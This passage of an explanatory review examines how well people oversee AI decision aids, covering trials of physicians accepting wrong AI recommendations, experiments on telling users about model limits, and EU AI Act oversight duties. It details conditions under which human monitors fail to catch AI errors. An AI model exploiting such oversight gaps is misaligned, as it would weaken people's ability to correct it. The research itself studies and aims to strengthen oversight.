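The unsafe doses were extreme, such as a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. An intensive care doctor can reject that without knowing anything about the AI, because it would be dangerous whoever recommended it. A wrong BI-RADS category or a tumour percentage that is ten points too high is harder to recognise. Expertise in the task can therefore replace knowledge of the machine when the wrong output is implausible, but it helps less when the output is one that a reasonable expert might give.

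The physicians also had the advantage of working without time pressure and with several sources of information about the patient. The researchers had told them that the AI had done well on past data but that nobody had yet tested it on new patients as they arrived. This warning may have made them more careful, but all of them received it, so the study can't measure its effect.

Eye-tracking worked for 19 of the physicians. They looked at the AI screen more after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one (960 fixations on average, against 700), but they did not look more at the AI's explanations or go back to the chart or monitor more often. They may have recognised the danger from the dose alone. In one unsafe scenario per physician, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind, and persuaded two junior doctors to let an unsafe recommendation through.

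The physicians in the experiment stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, but they also stopped 29% of the safe ones. If only 1 recommendation in 100 were unsafe, the same rates would mean stopping 83 unsafe and 2,871 safe ones out of 10,000, so about 97% of the stopped recommendations would be safe. Physicians might stop fewer if they had learned that unsafe advice was rare, since a third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe. Stopping a safe dose also does little harm if the doctor's own choice is as good. But if a hospital introduced an AI because it chose better doses than doctors did, the hospital would lose part of that benefit when doctors stopped safe recommendations.

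### Why committing to an answer first did not help

The intensive care physicians had to choose a dose before they saw the AI's recommendation. Researchers call such a requirement cognitive forcing. It is meant to make users examine the evidence themselves before the advice can narrow their search, as an aid's advice did for the flight planners.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors who had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's with doctors who did not. The paper describes all 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The others listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence, then saw the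 AI's answer and could revise their own.

All participants learned that the AI had been trained on 8,425 recordings from 1,500 people aged 21 or under and had been 96% accurate in validation tests. The researchers then lowered its accuracy in steps, from 90% in the first ten cases to 60% in the next ten, 50% in the next and zero in the last. In the last block, they also paired each heart sound with a visual display from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

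The participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Those who had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice did no better overall. In the last block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. That gap is less than two standard errors, by a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, so it is only weak evidence that having to answer first did harm. But this group's unaided answers did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, and they gave up some of these better answers after seeing the AI's advice.

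A simple calculation helps explain why. If a doctor working alone is right in 80% of cases, the AI is right in 96%, and their mistakes are independent, then only the AI is right in 19.2% of cases (0.96 × 0.20) and only the doctor is right in 3.2% (0.04 × 0.80). They disagree in 22.4% of cases, and the AI is right in 86% of those. The table shows the same calculation for the accuracy levels in the trial.

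| Accuracy of the AI | Cases in which doctor and AI disagree | Share of disagreements in which the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (as advertised) | 22% | 86% |
| 90% | 26% | 69% |
| 60% | 44% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 0% | 80% | 0% |

A doctor who believes the AI is 96% accurate, as advertised, should usually defer to it when she disagrees, even if she has listened carefully and committed to an answer. Cognitive forcing gives her an independent opinion but no reason to prefer it to the AI's. To justify keeping her own answer, she has to know that the AI is no longer 96% accurate.

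The growing number of disagreements was a clue, but it only showed that somebody was making mistakes, and nobody told the participants which answers were right. Many seem to have blamed themselves. In the group that committed to an answer first, confidence in the unaided answers fell sooner than trust in the AI, even though those answers were no less accurate than before. Average trust across both groups fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. After the experiment, 6 of the 48 participants reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

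Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure may have led participants to overestimate the AI and doubt themselves. They did not test this, because every participant saw the figure. If they are right, an accurate figure for the AI's performance in validation became harmful once the AI changed. The figure also gave participants no way to predict which cases the AI would get wrong.

The participants had little chance of identifying the fault, but a hospital or manufacturer can compare the AI's output with later diagnoses across many patients. Schlicker and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring. A warning that the AI had been wrong in half of last week's cases would have given the doctors evidence of the fault, which cognitive forcing could not provide.

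The last block doesn't show whether the lower accuracy or the mismatched display did more harm. The blocks also always came in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed, although the stable unaided answers make that less likely. In the first block, by contrast, participants would have done better to follow the AI every time, because it was right in 90% of cases and they were right in 81%.

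### Why language models give a user less to learn

The heart-sound AI performed a single task, and its developers could describe it in a few lines. Many doctors now ask questions of a large language model, a system such as ChatGPT that produces text in reply to almost any request. Developers first train such a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, then adjust it to give answers that people or other programs rate highly.

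| What a user would want to know | Heart-sound AI in the trial | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | One heart recording | Whatever the doctor types or uploads |
| Target | Normal or abnormal | Likely next words, then highly rated answers |
| Training cases | 8,425 recordings from 1,500 young people | A vast body of text that developers seldom list in full |
| Test results | Accuracy on one task | Scores on many tests, which may not resemble the doctor's question |

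Unlike the user of a hospital risk score, the doctor can reread her message and see which facts she gave the model. If she left out the patient's kidney disease, she knows the answer may ignore it. But she can't assume the model gave proper weight to everything she included.

Doctors can also infer less about a language model's blind spots from its training target. A careful reader who knew that a model predicted total medical cost could work out who would get misleadingly low scores. A doctor who knows that a language model is trained to produce likely and well-rated text can infer that a wrong answer may sound convincing, but not whether to expect one about drug doses or about rashes. The model also has no short list of excluded cases, and a supplier may replace it with a new version that makes different mistakes.

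*Artificial intelligence in otolaryngology* contrasts diagnostic tools that developers validate for one narrow use with language models, whose reliability may vary between clinical settings. An opinion piece in BMJ Future Health (2026) adds that regulators treat diagnostic AI in radiology as medical device software, while the generative AI in primary care is often general-purpose and unregulated. A family doctor may therefore find no official statement of what her system is for.

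### Physicians trained in AI literacy

General education about AI might help users who can't learn much about a particular model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 (Sánchez gives further details). The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult a language model's recommendations. One group received the recommendations unchanged, while the other received recommendations with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three cases.

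The physicians who received the model's errors reasoned less accurately, even though they had taken the AI training course and could ignore the model. The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead trained physicians. But as Sánchez points out, it had no group without AI training, so we don't know whether untrained physicians would have done worse. General training plausibly helps somewhat, since a description of automation errors helped the students in Skitka's flight simulator.

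Such a course can teach a doctor that language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements. That warning applies equally to all six recommendations, so it doesn't help her work out which three are wrong. If she responds by trusting every recommendation less, she will also reject more of the good ones.

The team's next trial gave physicians a signal about each case. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to one of two groups. Both groups assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also received a nudge, a prompt that steers behaviour without restricting choice, in two parts:

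- a statement of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test
- a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models of different families

Graders who did not know which physicians had received the nudge scored those physicians' reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit is probably real, but the interval includes very small effects. The physicians received both parts of the nudge together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The heart-sound trial gives some reason to think it was the traffic light, because participants there also saw an overall accuracy figure and still followed a failing AI.

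With the traffic light, a doctor doesn't need to know the model's weaknesses, as long as the other three models can detect them. They may detect errors that researchers write into the advice more easily than errors that ChatGPT makes itself, because language models learn from similar text and may share some of the same mistakes. Suppose ChatGPT gets 100 of 1,000 real cases wrong, and the other models would make the same mistake in 60 of them. Those 60 answers might get a green light, and doctors might check them less carefully than if they had seen no light.

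### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Another approach is to show the doctor the sources behind each answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a system called CORA that searches a medical library and gives the most relevant passages to a language model. The model answers from those passages and cites them. For the exam-style questions in the experiment, the library was 72 European skin-disease guidelines and a standard textbook.

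This gives the user back something like a list of inputs and exposes one blind spot, the questions that the library doesn't cover. CORA classified the evidence it found as sufficient for only 2,207 of 4,855 dermatology questions, and the researchers drew their experiment's questions from those.

Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. CORA's mistakes were real errors, not planted ones. The table covers the questions on which either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both.

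| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician adopted CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians almost always resisted the AI's wrong answers when no citation seemed to support them. When a citation did seem to support a wrong answer, they gave up a right answer they had already committed to in 15 of 23 cases. The cited passages can't really have established a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues think some covered the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence needed to settle the question.

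The physicians' behaviour was more reasonable than those 15 cases suggest. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements (84%) in which a citation seemed supportive, so following it was usually correct. It was also right in two-thirds of the disagreements without apparent support. The published counts imply that CORA's answers were right in 87.5% of all decisions, so the physicians would have scored about five points higher by always accepting them. They lost more by keeping wrong answers than by giving up right ones, although giving up a right answer may matter more to a doctor who would have treated the patient correctly without the AI.

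The evidence on resistance comes from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. An experiment that varied the citations independently of the answers could test whether the citations themselves affected physicians' decisions.

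CORA selects passages by how closely they match the question, so a passage can be relevant without proving the answer. A doctor who knows this can look for a sentence that rules out her answer and keep her answer if she finds none. Chanda and colleagues recommend that designers build this distinction into the display, for example by showing whether a source proves the answer or just concerns the same subject.

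Visual explanations can have a similar effect. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists were quicker to defer to an AI's diagnoses, right or wrong, when shown heatmaps that coloured the parts of an image that had influenced the AI.

### How often the advice is wrong

Most of these experiments measure what doctors do when advice is wrong, but the harm also depends on how often it is wrong. In the 40 test cases of Dratsch's study, 30% of the AI's suggestions were wrong. At that rate, the inexperienced radiologists' overall accuracy would be about 62%. If 5% were wrong and the radiologists kept the same habits, their accuracy would be about 77%. For the very experienced group, the figures would be about 71% and 80%, so experience matters less when the AI is better. But if doctors check a reliable aid less, as people did in the simulator studies, they might catch a smaller share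 of its rare errors.

A large Swedish trial of breast screening, which Sánchez also reviews, shows that an aid can help overall even though radiologists are vulnerable to wrong advice. Among 105,934 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 with the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. It also reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), so screening with AI does not seem to have missed more cancers.

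Expertise may also weaken as doctors come to depend on an aid. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. They found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detector, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it in the three months afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain the drop. If the loss of skill is real, doctors who regularly use an aid will become less able to notice its mistakes.

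The language models in these trials are also older than those available in late 2026. CORA used Llama 4 Scout, a model that hospitals can run on their own computers. Chanda and colleagues found that on a harder test based on recent case reports, CORA was right 62% of the time with Llama 4 and 80.5% with GPT-5. A newer model would probably give doctors fewer wrong answers, but the trials don't show whether doctors would resist a larger or smaller share of them.

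Wrongly overriding a model also does more harm when the model is better. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Sánchez reports that the median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. The physicians who had GPT-4 gained little from it, perhaps because they rejected good suggestions or asked the wrong questions, though the trial did not establish why.

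Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and always keeps her own answer when she disagrees with an AI. By the same arithmetic as in the heart-sound example, she makes about 1.4 mistaken overrides for each correct one if the AI is 85% accurate, and about 25 if it is 99% accurate.

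## Experiments that tell users what a model cannot see

In most of the trials with doctors, everyone who used the AI knew the same things about it. Those trials could measure how often doctors followed wrong advice, but not whether knowing more about the AI would have helped them reject that advice. To find that out, researchers have to tell only some users a fact about the AI, such as why it errs or which inputs it uses.

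Telling users what a model cannot see may make them follow all of its advice more or less often, or it may help them tell good advice from bad. Researchers can distinguish these effects by measuring responses to right and wrong advice separately, as RAIR and RSR do, but several of the experiments recorded only how much people said they trusted the aid.

### Why the aid makes mistakes

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which an automated aid helped people decide whether slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, showed a camouflaged soldier. Participants at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, much as people later lost faith in the forecasting model in the MBA experiment.

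Participants who learned why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, "even when the trust was unwarranted". The explanation helped when the aid was reliable, because people would otherwise have neglected the aid, but it presumably led them to accept more wrong answers when the aid was unreliable.

Knowing the cause of an error can make it seem less serious than it is. Someone who doesn't know why a machine failed may wonder whether it is broken, while someone who does may dismiss the failure as an exception. But knowing the cause isn't enough to know how often it arises. In an invented example, two aids both mistake tree shadows for soldiers, one on 2% of slides and the other on 40%. The same explanation applies to both, but only the first deserves much trust. A participant could make better use of the explanation by checking each slide for heavy shadow and doubting the aid only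 there.

The aid at Fort Sill had one narrow visual task. Many newer systems attach reasons or sources to each answer, but the problem remains. When the dermatology system CORA gave a citation that seemed to support its answer, physicians accepted more of its answers, both right and wrong.

### What the system can and cannot do

Manufacturers can also tell users what a system can and cannot do. *Calibrating trust through knowledge* (2018) tested this with 56 people in a driving simulator. They tried two automated driving systems, one with low capability and one with high. They trusted the automation more when they had information about its true capabilities and limits than when they had none. With that information, their average trust in the two systems was similar.

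In the study's approach, called "informed safety", drivers learn a system's safety limits so that they can adjust their trust to the right level. Similar trust in a weak system and a strong one could mean that drivers don't distinguish well between their capabilities, which Lee and See call poor resolution. It could also be reasonable: a driver who knows that the weaker system works only on clear motorways might trust it there as much as the stronger one, and plan to take the wheel everywhere else. Researchers can't separate these explanations using an average trust rating, but they could by recording whether drivers left each system on within its limits and took over outside them.

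Ventura and colleagues told members of the public about the limits of an AI, in the online skin-check study whose screen showed scores of 98 and 11. They randomly gave the 418 participants one of five introductions to the classifier:

- no example predictions
- two examples of confident, more reliable predictions
- two examples of unconfident predictions
- one example of each
- one example of each, plus a notice that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph may greatly change the prediction

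The researchers expected the notice to produce the best-calibrated trust. People who read it rated individual predictions differently from the group that saw no examples, but the differences were inconsistent. The notice had no reliable effect on trust in the system as a whole. It also didn't matter whether the examples showed the classifier at its best or its worst.

The notice may have had little effect because participants couldn't apply it to a particular photograph. They couldn't tell whether a slight rotation would have changed a mole's score, so the notice gave them the same reason for caution in all 15 cases they each rated. A dermatologist who recognises a different kind of lesion would find it more useful to know that the developers had trained the classifier only on melanomas and ordinary moles.

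Participants saw one of five sets of 15 cases, and the set seemed to matter far more than the introduction. On average, the set explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust in the predictions and the classifier's measured performance, and the introductions added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people respond more to the predictions they see than to what they learn beforehand. However, part of the 31% probably comes from the method, because most of the performance measures differed between the sets. A person who gave every prediction a trust rating of 70 would seem well calibrated with one set and badly calibrated with another. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the raw ratings.

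The participants also didn't decide whether anyone should have a biopsy, so the study can't show whether the notice would have changed how often they followed right or wrong predictions.

### Which facts the algorithm uses

A list of inputs is more specific than a general warning, so users can compare it with what they know about the case. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, studied people who sometimes knew something useful that the algorithm did not use. They suspected that such people average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they have valuable information of their own. They call this naïve advice-weighting.

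Giving an algorithm's forecast the same weight every time is a poor policy, as an invented example shows. The algorithm forecasts that a shop will sell 100 sun hats and 100 scarves, while the manager forecasts 140 of each. She knows that a television presenter will wear the hat next week, and the shop sells 140 hats. Her figure for scarves is a guess, and the shop sells 100.

| Weight on the algorithm | Forecast | Error for hats | Error for scarves | Total error |
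|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for both | 132 for each | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| 50% for both | 120 for each | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 80% for both | 108 for each | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| 0% for hats, 100% for scarves | 140 hats, 100 scarves | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the manager raises or lowers her trust in the algorithm equally for both products, she improves one forecast and worsens the other. To improve her forecasts overall, she has to treat the products differently, which requires knowing whether the algorithm has already taken the television appearance into account.

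In the first of three experiments, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to give those predictions a fixed weight, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. They followed the algorithm too closely when their own information was valuable and not closely enough when it was not.

In the second experiment, some participants also learned which features the algorithm used, though not how it combined them. This reduced prediction error by 25%, because they became better at choosing when to depart from the algorithm and by how much. The third experiment discouraged averaging and steered people towards starting from the algorithm's prediction and adjusting it only for their private information, which reduced error by 34%. The shop manager would start from 100, add 40 hats for the television appearance and make no adjustment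 for the scarves.

Outside the laboratory, people often have information worth adding. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that contextual information improved radiologists' performance, while AI predictions on average did not.

A list of inputs doesn't show how much a user's own evidence overlaps with the algorithm's, as with the nurse and the walking frame. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this problem mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. A person with private information receives an AI's recommendation and may combine the two badly. One way to do so, named in the paper's subtitle, is correlation neglect, or treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent, as the nurse did. The AI's effect depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows.

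### How the model calculates its answer

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether it helps to show users a model's whole calculation, not just a list of its inputs. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

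The researchers randomly varied whether people saw the model's weights or only its predicted price, and whether the model used two facts about each apartment (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from the display.

In the first experiment, each participant practised on ten apartments, seeing the true price after each estimate, then judged ten more ordinary apartments and two unusual ones. The unusual ones had one bedroom but two or three bathrooms, and the model badly overpriced them because it didn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. Two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction, even in an apartment likely to house only one or two people.

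For ordinary apartments, showing people the model's weights did not lead them to rely on the model more appropriately. People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, but they followed it no more closely than people who used the eight-input model without seeing its weights. Both groups would have made better estimates by always accepting their model's price.

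Showing people the model's weights tended to increase their incorrect reliance on it when the apartments were unusual. The table gives the results for the three-bathroom apartment and for a smaller apartment of the same kind used in the fourth experiment.

| Experiment | People | Main feature | Did people correct the error less when they saw the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
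| 2 | 750 | Prices reduced to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated all the prices before they met the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a message pointing out unusual apartments | Yes without the message, no clear difference with it |

In the first two experiments, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved away from the model's price for the apartment with two bathrooms. That apartment may not have been unusual enough to produce a difference.

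The result is surprising because the weights contained the information that people needed. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues were looking for a flaw when they used those same weights to design their test. They saw how much the model added for a bathroom and chose apartments that it would misprice as a result. The participants were estimating prices for a flat fee, so they had little reason to look for a flaw.

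The researchers think the numbers took up attention, so people were less likely to notice that the apartment was odd. To test this in the fourth experiment, they warned half of the participants in red text that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the model's price more, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

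Participants who saw the weights did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, as they should have if people follow a formula more because they understand it and find it sensible. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just considered, may have contributed in the first two experiments, where participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Those who could see the weights of the two-input model guessed most accurately, so on the unusual apartments many of them had probably just written down a price that was far too high. But the disadvantage remained when the fourth experiment dropped this step, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation. Attention fits the results best, although the researchers did not record where people looked.

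In the third experiment, people studied every apartment before they saw the model, which may have helped them notice the extra bathrooms. Answering first did not have a similar benefit in the heart-sound trial. The extra bathrooms were easy to see, whereas nothing obvious in a heart recording showed that the AI would get it wrong.

Most current models have far too many weights to display, so designers show users a summary, such as a heatmap or a written reason. These summaries are less cluttered than a page of numbers, but researchers need to test them in the same way on cases the model gets wrong. The experiments with apartments also involved only laypeople and a single kind of model. A property surveyor might have noticed the bathrooms whatever was on the screen.

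### Errors with a simple pattern

Users may not need to understand how a model calculates its answers if they can learn where the model goes wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes CAJA, an online game for studying this kind of learning. Players inspect box-like objects on an assembly line and decide, with an AI's advice, whether each one is defective. A player who accepts the AI's answer earns 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 cents if it is wrong. She can instead work out the answer herself, but she earns nothing for doing so.

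If the AI is right with probability *p*, accepting its answer pays on average when

*p* × 0.04 > (1 − *p*) × 0.16

which means that *p* must be above 80%. A player who accepts every answer from an AI that is exactly 80% accurate will break even on average. To make money, she has to learn the AI's error boundary, a rule that separates the objects it gets wrong from those it gets right.

Researchers can make the AI's error boundary easy or hard to learn. For example, "wrong on blue squares" is easier to remember than "wrong on blue squares, and on small red objects unless they are striped". Researchers can also make the errors less regular, so that the AI gets only some of the blue squares wrong. Players start without knowing the boundary and have to build a mental model of it as they play.

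Updates can make such knowledge harmful. In an invented example, an AI judges 100 objects and gets only the 20 blue squares wrong. The developers then release a version with 90% accuracy, which gets every blue square right but all ten red circles wrong.

| What the player does | Earnings with the old version | Earnings with the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | $0 | $2.00 |
| Works out blue squares herself, accepts the rest | $3.20 | $1.20 |
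| Works out red circles herself, accepts the rest | −$0.40 | $3.60 |

A player who had learned the old boundary would earn $2.00 less after the update, even though the AI had become more accurate, and would do worse than a player who had learned nothing. This is an argument for backward compatibility, meaning that a new version should still get right what the old one got right. When developers can't manage that, they can at least tell users which cases have changed.

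Users may not discover the change by themselves, as the heart-sound trial showed. The problem is more pressing with language models, because suppliers can replace them often.

Some real blind spots are as simple as the blue squares. A doctor could remember and apply the rule "The score is too low for patients with asthma", because she can see in the chart who has asthma. But she could hardly have learned the rule from her own patients, the way players learn from the objects in CAJA, so somebody else had to find the pattern and tell her.

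### Experience of the aid's failures

Practice with an aid that sometimes fails can teach users something a written warning cannot, but it can also distort their view of the aid. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, studied people who give corrections to an AI. In their first experiment, a simulated system drew boxes around objects in photographs. Some participants moved the boxes to the right place, while others only marked the system's answer as right or wrong. Some also wrongly believed that the system was learning from their feedback.

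Participants who corrected the boxes trusted the system less, and thought it less accurate, than those who only marked answers. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference. All the groups thought the system was getting worse over time, although its accuracy stayed constant.

In two further experiments, the system sorted texts by topic, and participants adjusted its list of the most relevant words. Correcting the system did not lower their trust or their estimates of its accuracy. This time everyone thought the system was improving, although again nothing had changed. Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the different results to the kind of feedback, because the position of a box is either right or wrong, whereas the relevance of a word is partly a matter of opinion. They may be right, but the experiments also switched from pictures to text, so another difference between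 the tasks could have been the cause.

A person who moves a misplaced box sees exactly where the system went wrong, so she has a good chance to learn what kinds of object it misses. Trust ratings don't measure whether she learned this, but they do show that working closely with errors can change a person's opinion of the whole system, even when its accuracy hasn't changed.

Whether practice can teach users about a blind spot also depends on which cases it includes and whether users learn the right answers. In the skin study, trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, but participants never found out which predictions were correct. In the first apartment experiment, participants saw the true prices during practice, but all ten practice apartments were ordinary, so nobody saw the model overprice an extra bathroom until the test. To teach users about a rare blind spot, a trainer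 has to deliberately choose practice cases that show it, which is possible only after someone has found it.

### Why some information helps and some does not

Most of these results fit the explanation that information helps when it tells users which cases to doubt. A general warning mostly changes their overall trust, and too much detail can use up the attention they need for the case in front of them. The list of inputs let people depart from the algorithm when they had information it did not use, while the notice in the skin study applied equally to every photograph.

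The apartment experiments show that this explanation is incomplete. Anyone could have used the weights to work out which prices to doubt, since they showed that the model would overprice extra bathrooms, but seeing them made people worse at correcting the error. The list of inputs didn't clearly help either. The two-input model left out the number of bedrooms, which was what made the apartment odd, yet its users were not noticeably better at correcting the price than users of the eight-input model, which included bedrooms.

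So users also need to recognise a doubtful case when it appears. In the apartment experiment, the red message pointed out such a case, and people who couldn't see the weights then corrected the price about as well as those who could. A similar signal may have helped physicians in the 2026 trial that put a traffic light beside each of ChatGPT's recommendations. But someone, or another program, has to detect the unusual case before a signal can flag it. The researchers in the apartment experiment could write their message because they had planted the problem themselves.

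The demand experiments may have turned out better than the apartment experiments because participants had private, clearly relevant information about a product and could ask whether the algorithm used it. Participants in the apartment experiments saw eight facts on the screen and had no particular reason to ask about any one of them, such as the number of bedrooms.

Agarwal and Moehring (2025) offer a different explanation of why people use AI badly. In their fact-checking experiment, people gave too little weight to confident AI predictions, more because they overrated their own evidence than because they underrated the AI. If that is common, information about the aid addresses only the smaller part of the problem. The shop manager could be certain that the algorithm had not used the television appearance and still add 40 hats when the appearance was worth 10.

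They calculate that the best arrangement in their setting is to let the AI decide the cases it is confident about and give people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction. Showing people that prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. An organisation could then spend less effort teaching users when to doubt the aid. But this works only if the AI is less confident when it is likely to be wrong, and the pneumonia model's error about asthma shows that it may not be.

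Wider evidence does not suggest that informing users usually works. In a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis looked at common interventions, such as explanations, meant to help people rely on AI appropriately. They counted positive effects in 7 studies, negative effects in 5 and no explicit effect in 6. The interventions differed too much for these counts to show how well any one of them works.

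None of the experiments that gave users information about an aid tested the effect of telling them which outcome the model predicts, the information that mattered most for the hospital scores. A researcher could test this by asking participants to estimate the final sale prices of apartments with a model's help, and telling half of them that the model predicts the seller's asking price. If the information works, those who have it should lower their estimates where sellers usually ask for more than the final sale price and leave their other estimates unchanged.

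In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) question how far any such experiment can guide real decisions. To measure whether trust is calibrated, a researcher must know the right answer and fix the user's goal in advance. An apartment's sale price can serve as the right answer, but many decisions have no equivalent. Benk and Sokol describe a hiker who takes a path that an AI correctly tells her is shorter. The path has no trees for shelter, and she gets caught in a storm, slips and injures her head. They think that asking whether she was right to trust the AI overlooks the harder question of what her goal should have been.

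The objection applies to child-welfare hotlines, where workers and the county disagreed about whether immediate safety or long-term risk should decide a case. It is a weaker objection to telling users what a model predicts. If the hiker had known that the AI compared only path lengths, she could have realized that it did not account for shelter and looked at the sky before choosing.

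## Laws that say what a human overseer must understand

Lawmakers have had to decide what users should know about a machine without waiting for such experiments. The European Union's AI Act will require companies to explain "high-risk" AI systems to the people who oversee them. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks whether clinicians can check the basis of a program's recommendation themselves. Another US rule requires suppliers of health-record software to describe their predictive tools until 28 December 2026.

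### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, classes a system as high-risk mainly by its use. Its list includes recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, and it also covers AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. It excludes purely military systems, so it would not apply to Patriot. Three of its articles deal with what an overseer understands:

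- Under Article 13, the provider, usually the developer, must supply instructions for use. They cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, and known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. Where appropriate, they also cover its performance for particular groups, its input data and its training data.
- Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that overseers can understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system.
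- Under Article 26, the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 requires the provider to make it possible for overseers to understand the system, which is easier than ensuring that they do. Article 26 comes closer to requiring actual understanding, but it doesn't specify how a hospital should test whether a doctor is competent to oversee a particular model.

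None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, delays of 16 and 12 months according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 26. But by August 2027 the European Commission must specify where Articles 13 and 14 can be limited for products whose own safety laws give equal protection.

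The amendments weakened Article 4, which covers all AI systems. The European Union's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024) required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The European Union explains that strict duties did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms.

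The change will matter less for high-risk systems once Article 26 applies. It may also help users judge blind spots less than it seems, because they can have general AI literacy without knowing where a particular model fails, as with the doctors in Pakistan who were trained in AI.

Article 13 might not have revealed that the American care-needs score predicted medical costs, because it doesn't expressly require providers to say which outcome the developers trained a model to predict. The provider could truthfully have written that the score was meant to find patients with complex needs. It could also have reported similar accuracy for Black and White patients, because the score predicted cost about equally well for both. A careful provider might have listed the use of cost as a limitation, but only if it had realised that cost was a poor substitute for need.

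Elsewhere, the Act requires the provider's technical documentation to state what the system is designed to optimise for, but that documentation goes to regulators and the bodies that assess the product. The overseer has no right to see it, although she could compare the stated aim with the patient in front of her.

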